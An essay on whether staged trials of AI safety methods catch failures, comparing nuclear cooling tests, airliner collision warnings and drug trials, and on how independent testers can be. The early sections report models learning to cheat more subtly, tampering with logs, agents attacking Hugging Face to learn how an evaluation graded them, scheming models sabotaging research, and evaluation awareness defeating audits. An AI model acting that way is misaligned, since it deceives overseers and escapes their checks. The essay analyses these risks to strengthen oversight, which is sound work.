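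Repairs can also remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A sufficiently capable agent might also tamper with the logs. Rein therefore wants developers to protect the systems that record and display an AI's actions as carefully as any other security-critical infrastructure.

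Both critics and supporters of staged validation can cite the attack on Hugging Face. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in order to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself, thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. If he is right, the attack gave a warning while the damage was still recoverable, which is what advocates of learning from small failures hope for. But OpenAI didn't notice the attack until Hugging Face called, and nothing guarantees another warning before a more serious attempt.

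Staged validation should work well for failures that weaker models also commit often and openly, such as false alarms, jailbreaks and clumsy break-ins, because these are the most likely to give early warning. It offers much less protection against a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to succeed at something worse.

### What experiments cannot check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a distinction that helps explain why more testing may not close this gap. In an essay on automating alignment research, he calls much of that research empirical, and it looks to him like normal science, which people can check with experiments. Other parts are more conceptual, and people evaluate them mainly by thinking hard about them, which he considers a comparatively weak check.

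Experiments can show whether a probe detects requests for malware, but they can only partly show whether good behaviour in a model that couldn't seize control predicts good behaviour in one that could. Researchers can look for trends across weaker models, but somebody still has to argue that the trend will continue, and no responsible developer would settle the question by giving a model a real opportunity to seize control.

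Even the empirical part of validation is immature. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months.

Carlsmith thinks the problem might be solved by first automating empirical research, then using the large amount of AI labour this makes available to improve ways of evaluating everything else, including methods for detecting scheming, in which a model secretly works towards gaining power. Staged validation is important in this plan, but it only has to establish that the automated researchers do reliable empirical work. Hidden failures are a problem even here, because a scheming model could sabotage the work or deliberately withhold its best ideas. Carlsmith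 also worries that people may not have enough time, or may not devote enough computing power and staff to the effort.

### The argument from speed

Time is short partly because developers replace their models quickly. If a developer releases a new model every six weeks, a four-month trial ends almost three models later. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. In *AI #192*, thezvi wrote that the second announcement "largely invalidates" his examination of Argon's safety documents, although he could still use that work as a basis for examining Carbon.

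AI development may be speeding up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. They measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't judge how convincing it is. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

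As a remedy, short delays in AI development may achieve very little. When Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks, the AI Futures Project put the change into its forecasting model. Lifland reports that the forecast arrival of dangerous capabilities moved back by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the length of the delay. The estimate assumes that research and development continue during the delay, so most of the progress expected in those six weeks still happens. Lifland's group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

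Having to wait before using each new model for AI research has a larger effect, because the wait applies again with every model.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
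| 60–90-day wait for every model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland's group calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They say the delay isn't longer because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

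These estimates all come from one model with very uncertain inputs, so they don't confirm each other. Someone who doubts that AI will soon automate its own development has little reason to accept them. They also don't show that the six weeks are worthless, because Anthropic can still spend all six on safety work before it trains that model. But if the estimates are right, the delay hardly changes how long everyone has before dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland's group concludes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

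Faster releases don't necessarily mean larger steps between models. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, adds that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly have a decisive advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, fears there won't be enough time to iterate. Both sides could be partly right, since a developer might get as many chances to correct its mistakes as before but have less time for each.

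### Many imperfect checks

Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, gives the best answer to the critics in *Putting up Bumpers*. He accepts that nobody is likely to understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt at it will work. He proposes catching the failures instead, much as bumpers on a bowling lane keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter.

The developer trains a model and audits it at several points, using many methods in parallel, such as red-teaming and interpretability. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. Once no warning signs remain, the developer releases the model gradually and keeps monitoring it. If a serious new sign appears, the developer looks for the cause again. Anthropic followed a small version of this process when it found partly trained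 versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and partially fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

The plan depends on two hypotheses: that repeated correction will produce a model without warning signs after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Bowman acknowledges that the rounds can undermine the second hypothesis, because each one selects to some degree for models that pass the checks. A model may eventually pass because it is good at evading them.

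To see how much this matters, let $m$ be the share of training attempts that produce a dangerously misaligned model, $e$ the chance that such a model passes every check, and $g$ the chance that an aligned model passes. The chance that a model that has passed is misaligned is

$$\frac{m\,e}{m\,e+(1-m)\,g}$$

If $m$ is 50%, $e$ is 1% and $g$ is 90%, the answer is about 1%. If the repeated rounds raise $e$ to 20%, the answer rises to 18%. If alignment is so difficult that $m$ is 99%, the answer is 52% even with $e$ at 1%. People who disagree about how hard alignment is will draw very different conclusions from the same clean audit. Bowman thinks that with excellent versions of all his checks, a developer could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm. He thinks that with only two or three checks and bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many.

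He designed the plan for early AGI at about the level of a human expert, and expects both hypotheses to start failing once models reason far better than people. By then he, like Carlsmith, hopes to have trustworthy AI researchers to help. Part of his case has already weakened. He assumed that if trends in model design continued, a model trying to evade the checks couldn't do much more reasoning without writing it out than the models of the time could, but GPT-6 Astra can already solve long problems without writing out any working. Each correction may also mean throwing away much of a training run, and the plan works only if competition leaves developers enough time.

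### Whether the checks fail together

Using many checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) illustrates this with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the methods always fail together, using ten is no better than using one.

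Even a small shared weakness makes a big difference. Suppose a developer has six checks that each miss 10% of misaligned models, and a probability $k$ that some common cause defeats all of them at once. The chance that a misaligned model gets past them all is then

$$k+(1-k)\times 0.1^6$$

If the checks have no common cause of failure, the probability that they all fail is one in a million. If $k$, the probability of a common cause that makes them all fail, is 1%, the overall probability is about 1%, which is ten thousand times as high. Adding more checks with the same weakness hardly lowers it.

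Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, its variant with AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor were vulnerable to the same five conditions, including sudden jumps in capability and models that pretend early in training to be aligned. Six of the seven methods were vulnerable to models that behave well in training but generalise dangerously to new situations. Debate and representation engineering (which changes a model's internal activations) complemented each other well, but both had this last weakness.

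Dung and Mai based the comparison on their own judgement and call it highly exploratory. It covers ways of training and designing models but leaves out the monitors and adversarial tests that make up most of Bowman's bumpers, which Dung and Mai consider promising precisely because they work so differently. Their results therefore support the general worry but don't show that the bumpers would fail together. Evaluation awareness is a more direct threat, since a model that recognises tests could pass several kinds of behavioural audit for the same reason. Interpretability and monitoring of real use might still catch such a model.

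Bowman suggests measuring how often the checks fail together, which can't be worked out from their separate error rates. Researchers who know every check would deliberately build misaligned models designed to get past all of them and then take some fake harmful action. If 300 independently built models all failed to get through, a developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such models would succeed. Bowman cautions that a failed attempt by these researchers is only indirect evidence of safety, because the range of possible misaligned models is so large. The researchers would also be building their test models from today's models.

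## Whether larger trials find failures that smaller tests miss

Staged validation assumes that a larger trial can reveal problems that earlier tests could not. AI's history is too short to test this assumption, but nuclear power, aviation and medicine offer decades of evidence. Large trials changed experts' minds in all three fields, though not always by revealing a new failure. The largest nuclear cooling tests showed that earlier fears had been exaggerated. In aviation, testers had already noticed a fault in a collision warning system before airlines installed it.

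### Emergency cooling and the semiscale tests

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency core cooling system quickly pumps in more water.

Until the mid-1960s, American regulators expected the containment building around a reactor to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the regulator's official history, describes how larger reactors undermined that assumption. Designs grew from 500 to 1,000 megawatts while operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. In 1967 an expert committee concluded that a melted core could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. Public safety then depended heavily on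 the emergency cooling system, for which there was very little experimental evidence.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, ran a series of "semiscale" tests in Idaho between November 1970 and March 1971. The test core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and was heated by electricity rather than nuclear fuel. Researchers let the cooling water escape through a break in the system, then injected emergency water. High steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break.

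The apparatus differed from a real reactor in so many ways that the result didn't show that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant. But nobody had predicted it, which cast doubt on the calculations engineers used to show that the system would work.

The AEC first tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, which forced some plants to reduce their power. Critics called the rules vague, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories had similar doubts. The AEC then held public hearings, which began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The transcripts filled more than 22,000 pages and exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts. The final rules, announced in December 1973, made small but important changes to the interim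 ones.

### What the LOFT reactor corrected

The AEC had been planning a larger test, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) in Idaho, since the early 1960s. Its reactor was a small working version of a commercial plant. In the original plan, operators would break a coolant pipe, withhold the emergency water and study the fuel as it melted. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, regulators wondered how much they could learn from a small reactor about large ones. The AEC therefore changed LOFT's purpose to checking the computer programs that predicted how large reactors would behave in an accident.

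The change took time and money, and the AEC was also diverting funds from LOFT to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor. Quality standards were so strict that suppliers refused to bid for one of the pumps. LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel on 9 December 1978, according to *Quick look report on LOFT nuclear experiment L2-2*. That was about eight years after the first semiscale tests. The test came too late to influence most decisions to build, because American utilities had ordered 68 reactors in 1966–68 and ordered no more for many years after 1978.

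The test simulated a complete break in a main pipe with the reactor at half power. Time reported that the fuel's metal casing reached 516°C and soon cooled to 149°C. Water rewetted the whole core about seven seconds after the break, which pretest calculations had not predicted, according to *Preliminary posttest analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiment L2-2*. The fuel therefore stayed cooler than expected. *Analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* concluded that the same thing would probably happen in a large commercial reactor, and that safety calculations were more cautious than people had thought.

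The semiscale and LOFT tests both contradicted the calculations, but in opposite directions. LOFT would have given the AEC reason to regret shutting down every reactor after the semiscale tests, but ignoring those tests would have meant relying on calculations that it had no good reason to trust.

Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the first LOFT test meaningless because the reactor had less than 2% of the output of a typical plant. His objection was reasonable, since a favourable result might depend on something peculiar to small reactors. An experiment in June 1982 partly answered it. Researchers slowed the coolant pumps in an unusual way to prevent the early rewetting that had kept the fuel cool in previous tests. The casing reached 804°C, still well below the regulatory limit of 1,204°C. Modro, Aksen and colleagues (1989), in *Review of LOFT Large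 Break Experiments*, also found that temperatures in the large-break tests stayed well below the limit.

Public money funded most of this work, much as the government had earlier subsidised demonstration power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, ran 36 experiments at the government-owned reactor. Other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) then joined the United States for eight more, according to *An account of the OECD LOFT Project*. In the last nuclear test, in July 1985, researchers deliberately melted a bundle of fuel.

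### The accident that LOFT was not designed to test

On 28 March 1979, 109 days after the first nuclear LOFT test, about half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The immediate cause was a relief valve that stuck open. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and reduced its flow to a trickle.

Regulators had assumed that a severe loss of coolant would most likely begin with a break in a large pipe, and LOFT's first nuclear tests simulated that accident. The tests provided good evidence about large pipe breaks, but couldn't show how operators would respond to confusing instruments. LOFT later simulated the Three Mile Island accident, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility*.

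Better use of operating records might have helped more than another experiment. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had gathered and shared reports of them. The NRC later set up an office to review such reports, gave more attention to small failures and tightened operator training. This is a good argument for AI companies to pool reports of minor incidents, because an important failure at one developer may resemble a harmless one at another.

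Like reactor builders, AI developers extrapolate when they use evidence from one model to judge a more capable successor. But water and steam obey the same physical laws in every reactor. LOFT's designers could keep the ratio of coolant to power close to that of a commercial plant, test the computer programs against the results, and then use those programs to make predictions for larger reactors. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting how a safety method will perform on the next model. LOFT's results also stayed relevant for decades, whereas a probe may need retraining within weeks.

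AI developers are better off than reactor engineers in another respect, because they can test some methods at full scale. Nobody could responsibly break the main pipe of a working power station to see what happened, so LOFT had to be small. A developer can run a new filter on all of a service's traffic in shadow deployment, so for ordinary errors there is no need to extrapolate from a small test.

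### Collision warnings in airliners

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a cockpit device that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and warns pilots of possible collisions. The version on large airliners, TCAS II, can also instruct the pilot to climb or descend. This instruction is a resolution advisory. TCAS estimates the time left before two aircraft are closest as

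$$\tau=\frac{r}{v}$$

where $r$ is the distance between them and $v$ is the speed at which it is shrinking. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds left. In the 1989 design, this was the threshold for an advisory above 10,000 feet, provided that their altitudes also put them at risk.

Engineers knew from the beginning that false alarms could make an aircraft collision avoidance system useless. Several manufacturers built systems in the late 1960s and early 1970s that worked in staged encounters, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines rejected them because analysis showed that they would produce too many unnecessary alarms in the crowded airspace around airports.

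The FAA tested TCAS with millions of computer simulations and with trials on scheduled flights. The table lists the main trials and when general use began.

| Trial | Aircraft | Flying time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piedmont Airlines, 1981–82, displays hidden from pilots | 2 | About 900 hours | Data on how often alerts occurred and whether they were suitable |
| Piedmont Airlines, 1987–88, displays visible | 1 | About 1,200 hours | Pilots liked the system, but there were more alerts than expected |
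| United and Northwest, from 1988 | 4 | About 4,500 hours | Nearly unanimous view that TCAS was ready for wider use |
| General use, from June 1990 | 48% of the required US fleet by the end of 1991 | Not reported | Unnecessary alerts, large altitude changes and disruption to air traffic control |

In the first Piedmont trial, a shadow deployment, the system recorded its decisions on real flights without showing them to the pilots. In the second, pilots could see the advisories but follow them only in clear weather. The FAA partly funded the airline trials, and the airlines and manufacturers contributed money, staff and equipment.

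### Why four aircraft were not enough

Before the fleet installation began, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989) that no more than two airliners with TCAS II had ever flown at the same time. It argued that nobody could understand how pilots, controllers and the equipment would affect one another until many aircraft had it. It recommended equipping perhaps 15–30% of the fleet, or 600 to 1,200 aircraft, by the end of 1990 and carefully studying the results.

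So many aircraft were necessary because two equipped aircraft rarely meet when few carry TCAS. If a share $s$ of aircraft carry it and encounters are random, both aircraft are equipped in about $s^2$ of encounters. That is about 2% of encounters when 15% of the fleet is equipped, and 23% when 48% is. With two equipped aircraft in a fleet of about 4,000, it would be one encounter in eight million.

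If a developer gives a new safety method to a random 1% of AI agents, both agents will have it in only one of every 10,000 interactions between two agents. A randomised rollout to individual accounts could therefore measure false alarms well and still miss a problem that arises only when two protected agents interact. Assigning the method to whole companies or groups of agents would produce more of these interactions.

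### The alerts that pilots did not want

After a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, Congress required TCAS II on all airliners with more than 30 seats by the end of 1991, without waiting for the evaluation that its advisers recommended. It later extended the deadline to 1993.

Between June 1990 and October 1991, about 2,400 pilots and 1,700 controllers answered FAA questionnaires. They reported 359 unnecessary advisories during normal air traffic procedures, 86 altitude deviations of more than 1,000 feet, and 30 cases in which pilots unnecessarily broke off an approach to an airport. These figures appear in the General Accounting Office's *Aviation Safety* (1992), an audit for Congress. They can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. Some reports were also exaggerated, since only five of the 23 large altitude deviations that an FAA contractor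 checked had exceeded 1,000 feet.

Ordinary climbs caused one common type of false alarm. Flight Safety Foundation (1992) describes an aircraft that is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute and is due to level off 1,000 feet below another. When it is 1,500 feet below, it would reach the other's altitude in 30 seconds at that rate, so TCAS issues an advisory. The pilot has already begun to level off by then, but the software doesn't detect this until the gap has narrowed to 1,150 feet. Controllers at Dallas–Fort Worth routinely held departing flights at 10,000 feet and arriving ones at 11,000, so this happened often. Crews followed 37 of the 43 advisories issued there to aircraft in level flight.

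The smaller tests had caught at least part of the problem. According to the General Accounting Office, flight tests had revealed the unnecessary alerts, but the FAA and the industry decided against further testing because of the legal deadline. Instead, they let pilots turn off the climb and descend instructions in some situations, including the final approach. This failed partly because some airlines required pilots to leave the instructions on. By the time the FAA planned a proper correction, about half the fleet had the equipment.

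The auditors traced the problem further back, to how the FAA had defined the system's requirements. It had written the collision avoidance rules in a detailed notation close to computer code. This ensured that equipment from three manufacturers would work together but gave pilots and controllers little chance to judge whether the rules suited their work. The FAA could verify that the equipment followed the rules but had not validated that the rules met users' needs. A developer makes the same mistake if it tests whether a filter follows its written policy but never asks chemists or programmers whether the policy blocks their ordinary work.

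### From version 6.04a to version 7.1

The FAA planned to reduce false alarms by making alerts come later, which would shorten pilots' warning time at low altitude by a fifth or more. Boeing and some pilots and engineers wanted the change fully validated first. Two of the three TCAS manufacturers did not plan to adopt it, because their airline customers considered the loss of warning time more serious than the false alerts.

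The FAA replied that waiting was also dangerous, because some pilots were ignoring TCAS or turning it off. It had in mind a 1978 airliner crash at Pensacola, Florida. The flight engineer had turned off a different device, which warned when the plane was too close to the ground, and investigators concluded that this contributed to the crash. False alarms can therefore cause missed warnings as well as annoyance.

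Version 6.04, which reduced nuisance alerts, became available in late 1992. According to Drumm (1996), the FAA then required version 6.04a by the end of 1994 because both earlier versions had a potential safety problem. The problem gave some support to the people who had wanted more validation, although it predated the changes they had objected to.

Later revisions dealt with human behaviour that simulations had predicted poorly. Studies of radar data before installation found that following an advisory required an altitude change of less than 300 feet in 90% of cases. In service, pilots often climbed or descended much further. Some thought that "climb" meant climbing to the next permitted altitude, 1,000 feet away, and others didn't notice when the danger had passed. Version 7.0, approved in 1997, gave pilots clearer instructions and reduced the number of advisories.

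A more serious problem appeared only after years of widespread use. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS instruction to climb, and the software did not reverse its advice to the other crew. The FAA and its European counterparts made reversals possible in more situations with version 7.1, approved in June 2008. Holland (2013) says developing and validating this version took nearly six years, though it contained only a few changes.

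The Federal Aviation Administration, however, cites safety studies in which TCAS reduced near collisions by more than 90%, even counting those it caused. Complaints about unnecessary alerts continued, and Olszta and Olson later examined 36,689 advisories from five busy areas to find out whether nuisance alerts existed and how they affected air traffic.

TCAS is probably the closest of the three cases to an AI filter. In the 15 years before 1989, only two mid-air collisions in US airspace involved large airliners, so nearly every advisory would come when no collision was going to happen. A misuse filter has the same problem because attacks are rare. People will stop using either system if it raises too many false alarms, although pilots can switch TCAS off themselves, while a chatbot's users can usually only rephrase their question or change supplier.

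The comparison with TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, fails when someone is trying to defeat the safeguard. TCAS depends on other aircraft reporting their altitude correctly, and almost all pilots want to avoid a collision. Someone attacking an AI system's filter wants it to fail and will try again after being blocked.

### What each phase of a drug trial establishes

Nuclear cooling and TCAS are single cases, but drug development provides success rates for thousands of products. The lengths in the table come from *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*. The success rates cover 2011–2020 and come from an analysis by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association.

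| Phase | Typical participants | What it establishes | Average length of a trial | Drugs that advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 people, often healthy volunteers | Which doses people can tolerate and how the body processes the drug | 1.6 years | 52% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | First evidence of benefit, common side effects and a suitable dose | 2.9 years | 29% |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether benefits outweigh harms, usually compared with a placebo or existing treatment | 3.8 years | 58% |
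| 4 | Thousands of patients, after approval | Rare or delayed harms, and results in ordinary use | Varies | – |

A drug counts as advancing from phase 3 if the company applied for approval. Regulators approved about 91% of applications, so around 8% of the drugs that entered phase 1 reached the market. In the United States, drug companies partly fund the regulator through fees.

About four in ten drugs that did well enough to enter phase 3 went no further. This is the best evidence that larger trials often reverse a favourable result, though some companies stopped for commercial reasons. Phase 3 trials also usually last longer and measure outcomes that matter more to patients, so their size isn't the only reason for the different results.

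Luck in the smaller trials explains part of the drop. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 2 and 20 of them work. If the trials pass 80% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't, 16 working drugs and 8 ineffective ones will advance to phase 3. A third of the drugs in phase 3 would then fail even if it only repeated the phase 2 tests without error.

When AI developers try many versions of a method and keep the one that scores best, luck can inflate its score. The best of AlphaEvolve's many probe designs, for example, will probably do slightly worse on new data. A small second test on cases not used to choose the design could be enough to reveal the difference.

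### Torcetrapib, a drug that succeeded by the wrong measure

Some harms can be detected only in a very large trial. Pfizer developed torcetrapib to prevent heart disease by raising HDL, often called "good cholesterol". In smaller trials, the drug raised HDL substantially and blood pressure slightly, but the likely benefit seemed to outweigh the risk from higher blood pressure.

The phase 3 trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. About half took torcetrapib with an established cholesterol drug, and the rest took the established drug alone. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, or "bad cholesterol", had fallen by 25%. Yet 93 patients in that group died, compared with 59 in the other group, and the risk of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 on the advice of the independent board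 that monitored its safety.

The death rates in ILLUMINATE's two groups were about 1.2% and 0.8%. With 500 patients per group, there would have been about six deaths in one and four in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 7,700 patients per group by the standard formula for comparing two rates, and ILLUMINATE had about 7,500. A trial half as large could easily have missed it.

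Measuring cholesterol in more patients, however, would only have made the drug look better. The trial revealed the harm because it counted deaths and heart attacks. With OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, users' ratings similarly improved while the model's behaviour got worse. Like cholesterol, the number of requests an AI filter blocks is easy to measure, but a developer still needs evidence that attackers get less useful help.

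Later drugs that acted on the same protein didn't increase deaths in their large trials, and one modestly reduced heart attacks. So neither good nor bad results carried over reliably, even between closely related drugs. AI developers have the same problem with successive models, but they can compare two models on millions of identical prompts.

### Products that change and users who attack

An approved drug is the same molecule that was tested in the trial. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* explains that a company that modifies a drug needs new studies to show that the old evidence still applies, and that it can market the drug only for groups of patients in which it has convincing evidence. General-purpose AI is not limited in this way to the uses for which it has been tested. The essay suggests narrowing what models are used for until developers can test those uses properly,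 but this would remove much of what customers pay for.

Time is an even greater problem. Clinical testing takes six to seven years on average for drugs other than cancer treatments, about as long as the work on TCAS version 7.1. A developer that releases a model every six weeks would release about 50 more in that time.

In medicine, regulators make an exception for influenza vaccines. Manufacturers change the strains in most years without having to repeat the full series of trials, because the production method stays the same and people have long experience with it. An AI developer could similarly run a long trial of a filter's design, the rules for human review or the system for reporting incidents, and then a short test for each new model. This would be sensible only if the developer had first shown that the short test predicts the result of the long one. AI safety methods don't yet have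 the kind of record that makes such a judgement possible for TCAS and influenza vaccines.

Hostile users are harder to fit into any of the three comparisons. Drug trials test whether a medicine harms the patients who take it, not whether somebody could use it against others. Nuclear regulators tightened security against sabotage at plants and during transport in the 1970s, but they treated this separately from testing emergency cooling. Unlike steam or a disease, hostile users can study published test results to find ways around them.

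In tests of resistance to attack, better conditions for the attackers may matter more than extra hours of testing. Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 gave attackers immediate feedback and a more practical filter to attack, and it produced a universal jailbreak. An earlier programme of similar size had not produced one, and a much larger repeat of that programme might still have missed it.

Drug trials offer a partial remedy for evaluation awareness. Patients may feel better because they know they are being treated, and doctors who know may judge them more favourably, so researchers often hide from both groups who is getting the drug. OpenAI's simulation with past conversations resembles such a blinded trial, because models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use. But hiding a test from a capable model may be harder than hiding a treatment from patients, who usually can't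 identify the drug by the pill's shape, because the model may find clues that the test's designers never noticed.

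## Whether testers can be independent of those who pay

Even a well-designed trial can mislead if the people running it have reasons to want a particular result. It matters who pays the tester, which is where debates usually start, but it matters at least as much who chooses the tester, who controls access to the product and its records, and who may publish the results. A tester may be independent in only some of these respects. Transluce, for example, takes no fee from OpenAI for its pilot, but it needs OpenAI's approval for its staff and for any further access.

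Even for payment, the amount matters less than how it depends on the result. Suppose a tester earns an income $F$ from a developer, and loses it with probability $q_g$ after a good report and $q_b$ after a bad one. The average cost to the tester of writing a bad report is then

$$F\,(q_b-q_g)$$

Suppose a tester earns $2 million a year from a developer, and the probability of losing that income is 10% after a clean report and 40% after a report of a serious fault. Reporting a serious fault then costs the tester $600,000 on average. If the law sets the fee and the developer owes it whatever the result, the two probabilities are equal and reporting the fault costs the tester nothing, even though the developer still pays the whole bill.

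Drug review, aircraft certification, weapons testing and car crash tests combine the four features differently.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who controls access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review | Mostly drug companies, through fees set by law | Government | Companies, but they need to submit data to get approval | The regulator, apart from trade secrets |
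| Delegated aircraft certification | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, under the regulator's oversight | Manufacturer | Findings go to the regulator |
| Pentagon operational testing | Department of Defense | President, with the Senate's consent | The department, though the law entitles testers to its records | The testing office |
| Insurer-funded crash tests | Car insurers | The insurers' own institute | Nobody, since the institute can buy the cars | The institute |

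### Fees that drug companies pay their regulator

American drug companies run and pay for their own trials, and staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review the data and decide whether to approve each drug. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge the companies a user fee for these reviews. In return, the agency committed to goals for how quickly it would finish them, as FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* explains.

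According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* for the year to September 2025, a company pays the agency an application fee when it submits a drug and an annual fee for each eligible approved product. Dividing the money collected by the number of payers gives about $4.3 million for a full application and $404,000 a year for a product. Small businesses can apply for a waiver on their first application, and many drugs for rare diseases are exempt. The fees covered 77% of the $1.76 billion the agency spent on drug review.

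A regulator that gets three quarters of its money from the companies it regulates sounds badly compromised, but the design of the fees removes much of the conflict. The application fee falls due on submission, so the FDA loses nothing by rejecting a drug. The annual fees do come only from approved products, and they are meant to supply 80% of the revenue. However, the law determines the total first, and the FDA then divides it among the products:

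$$\text{annual fee per product}=\frac{0.8\,T}{N}$$

Here $T$ is the target revenue for the year and $N$ is the expected number of paying products. Approving one more drug raises $N$ and slightly lowers each product's fee, but doesn't change the agency's planned income. The FDA must also spend a minimum amount of public money on drug review, so fees can't replace it entirely. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million.

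No single company can punish the FDA for a rejection, but the industry as a group can bargain over how the agency works, above all how fast. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and American Action Forum's *Primer* describes each renewal as a negotiated agreement that pairs the money with performance goals. The current authority expires on 30 September 2027, and without a renewal the FDA could no longer collect the fees, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association. At the end of September 2025, the agency had enough fee money in reserve for about 11.5 weeks.

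BIO credits the fees with largely eliminating the "drug lag", the delay before new medicines reached American patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

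Other research is less reassuring about safety after approval. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Of every 100 drugs approved under the new system, 26.7 later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2 before. The study could not establish that the law caused the increase, because the drugs and the monitoring of side effects had also changed.

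*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reports that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed how the study had classified some of the drugs. If the finding is right, payment alone can't explain it, because companies paid fees for both groups. The deadline is the more likely cause, and a regulator funded entirely by taxes could make the same mistake under the same deadline.

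### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The FAA, the regulator behind the TCAS trials, lets some manufacturers do part of its work through a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. A unit inside the company can confirm on the agency's behalf that a design or a finished aircraft meets the rules. The members of Boeing's unit are supposed to represent the FAA, but they are on Boeing's payroll and work among the people whose designs they judge.

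The scheme came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new flight control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a reading from a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know the software existed.

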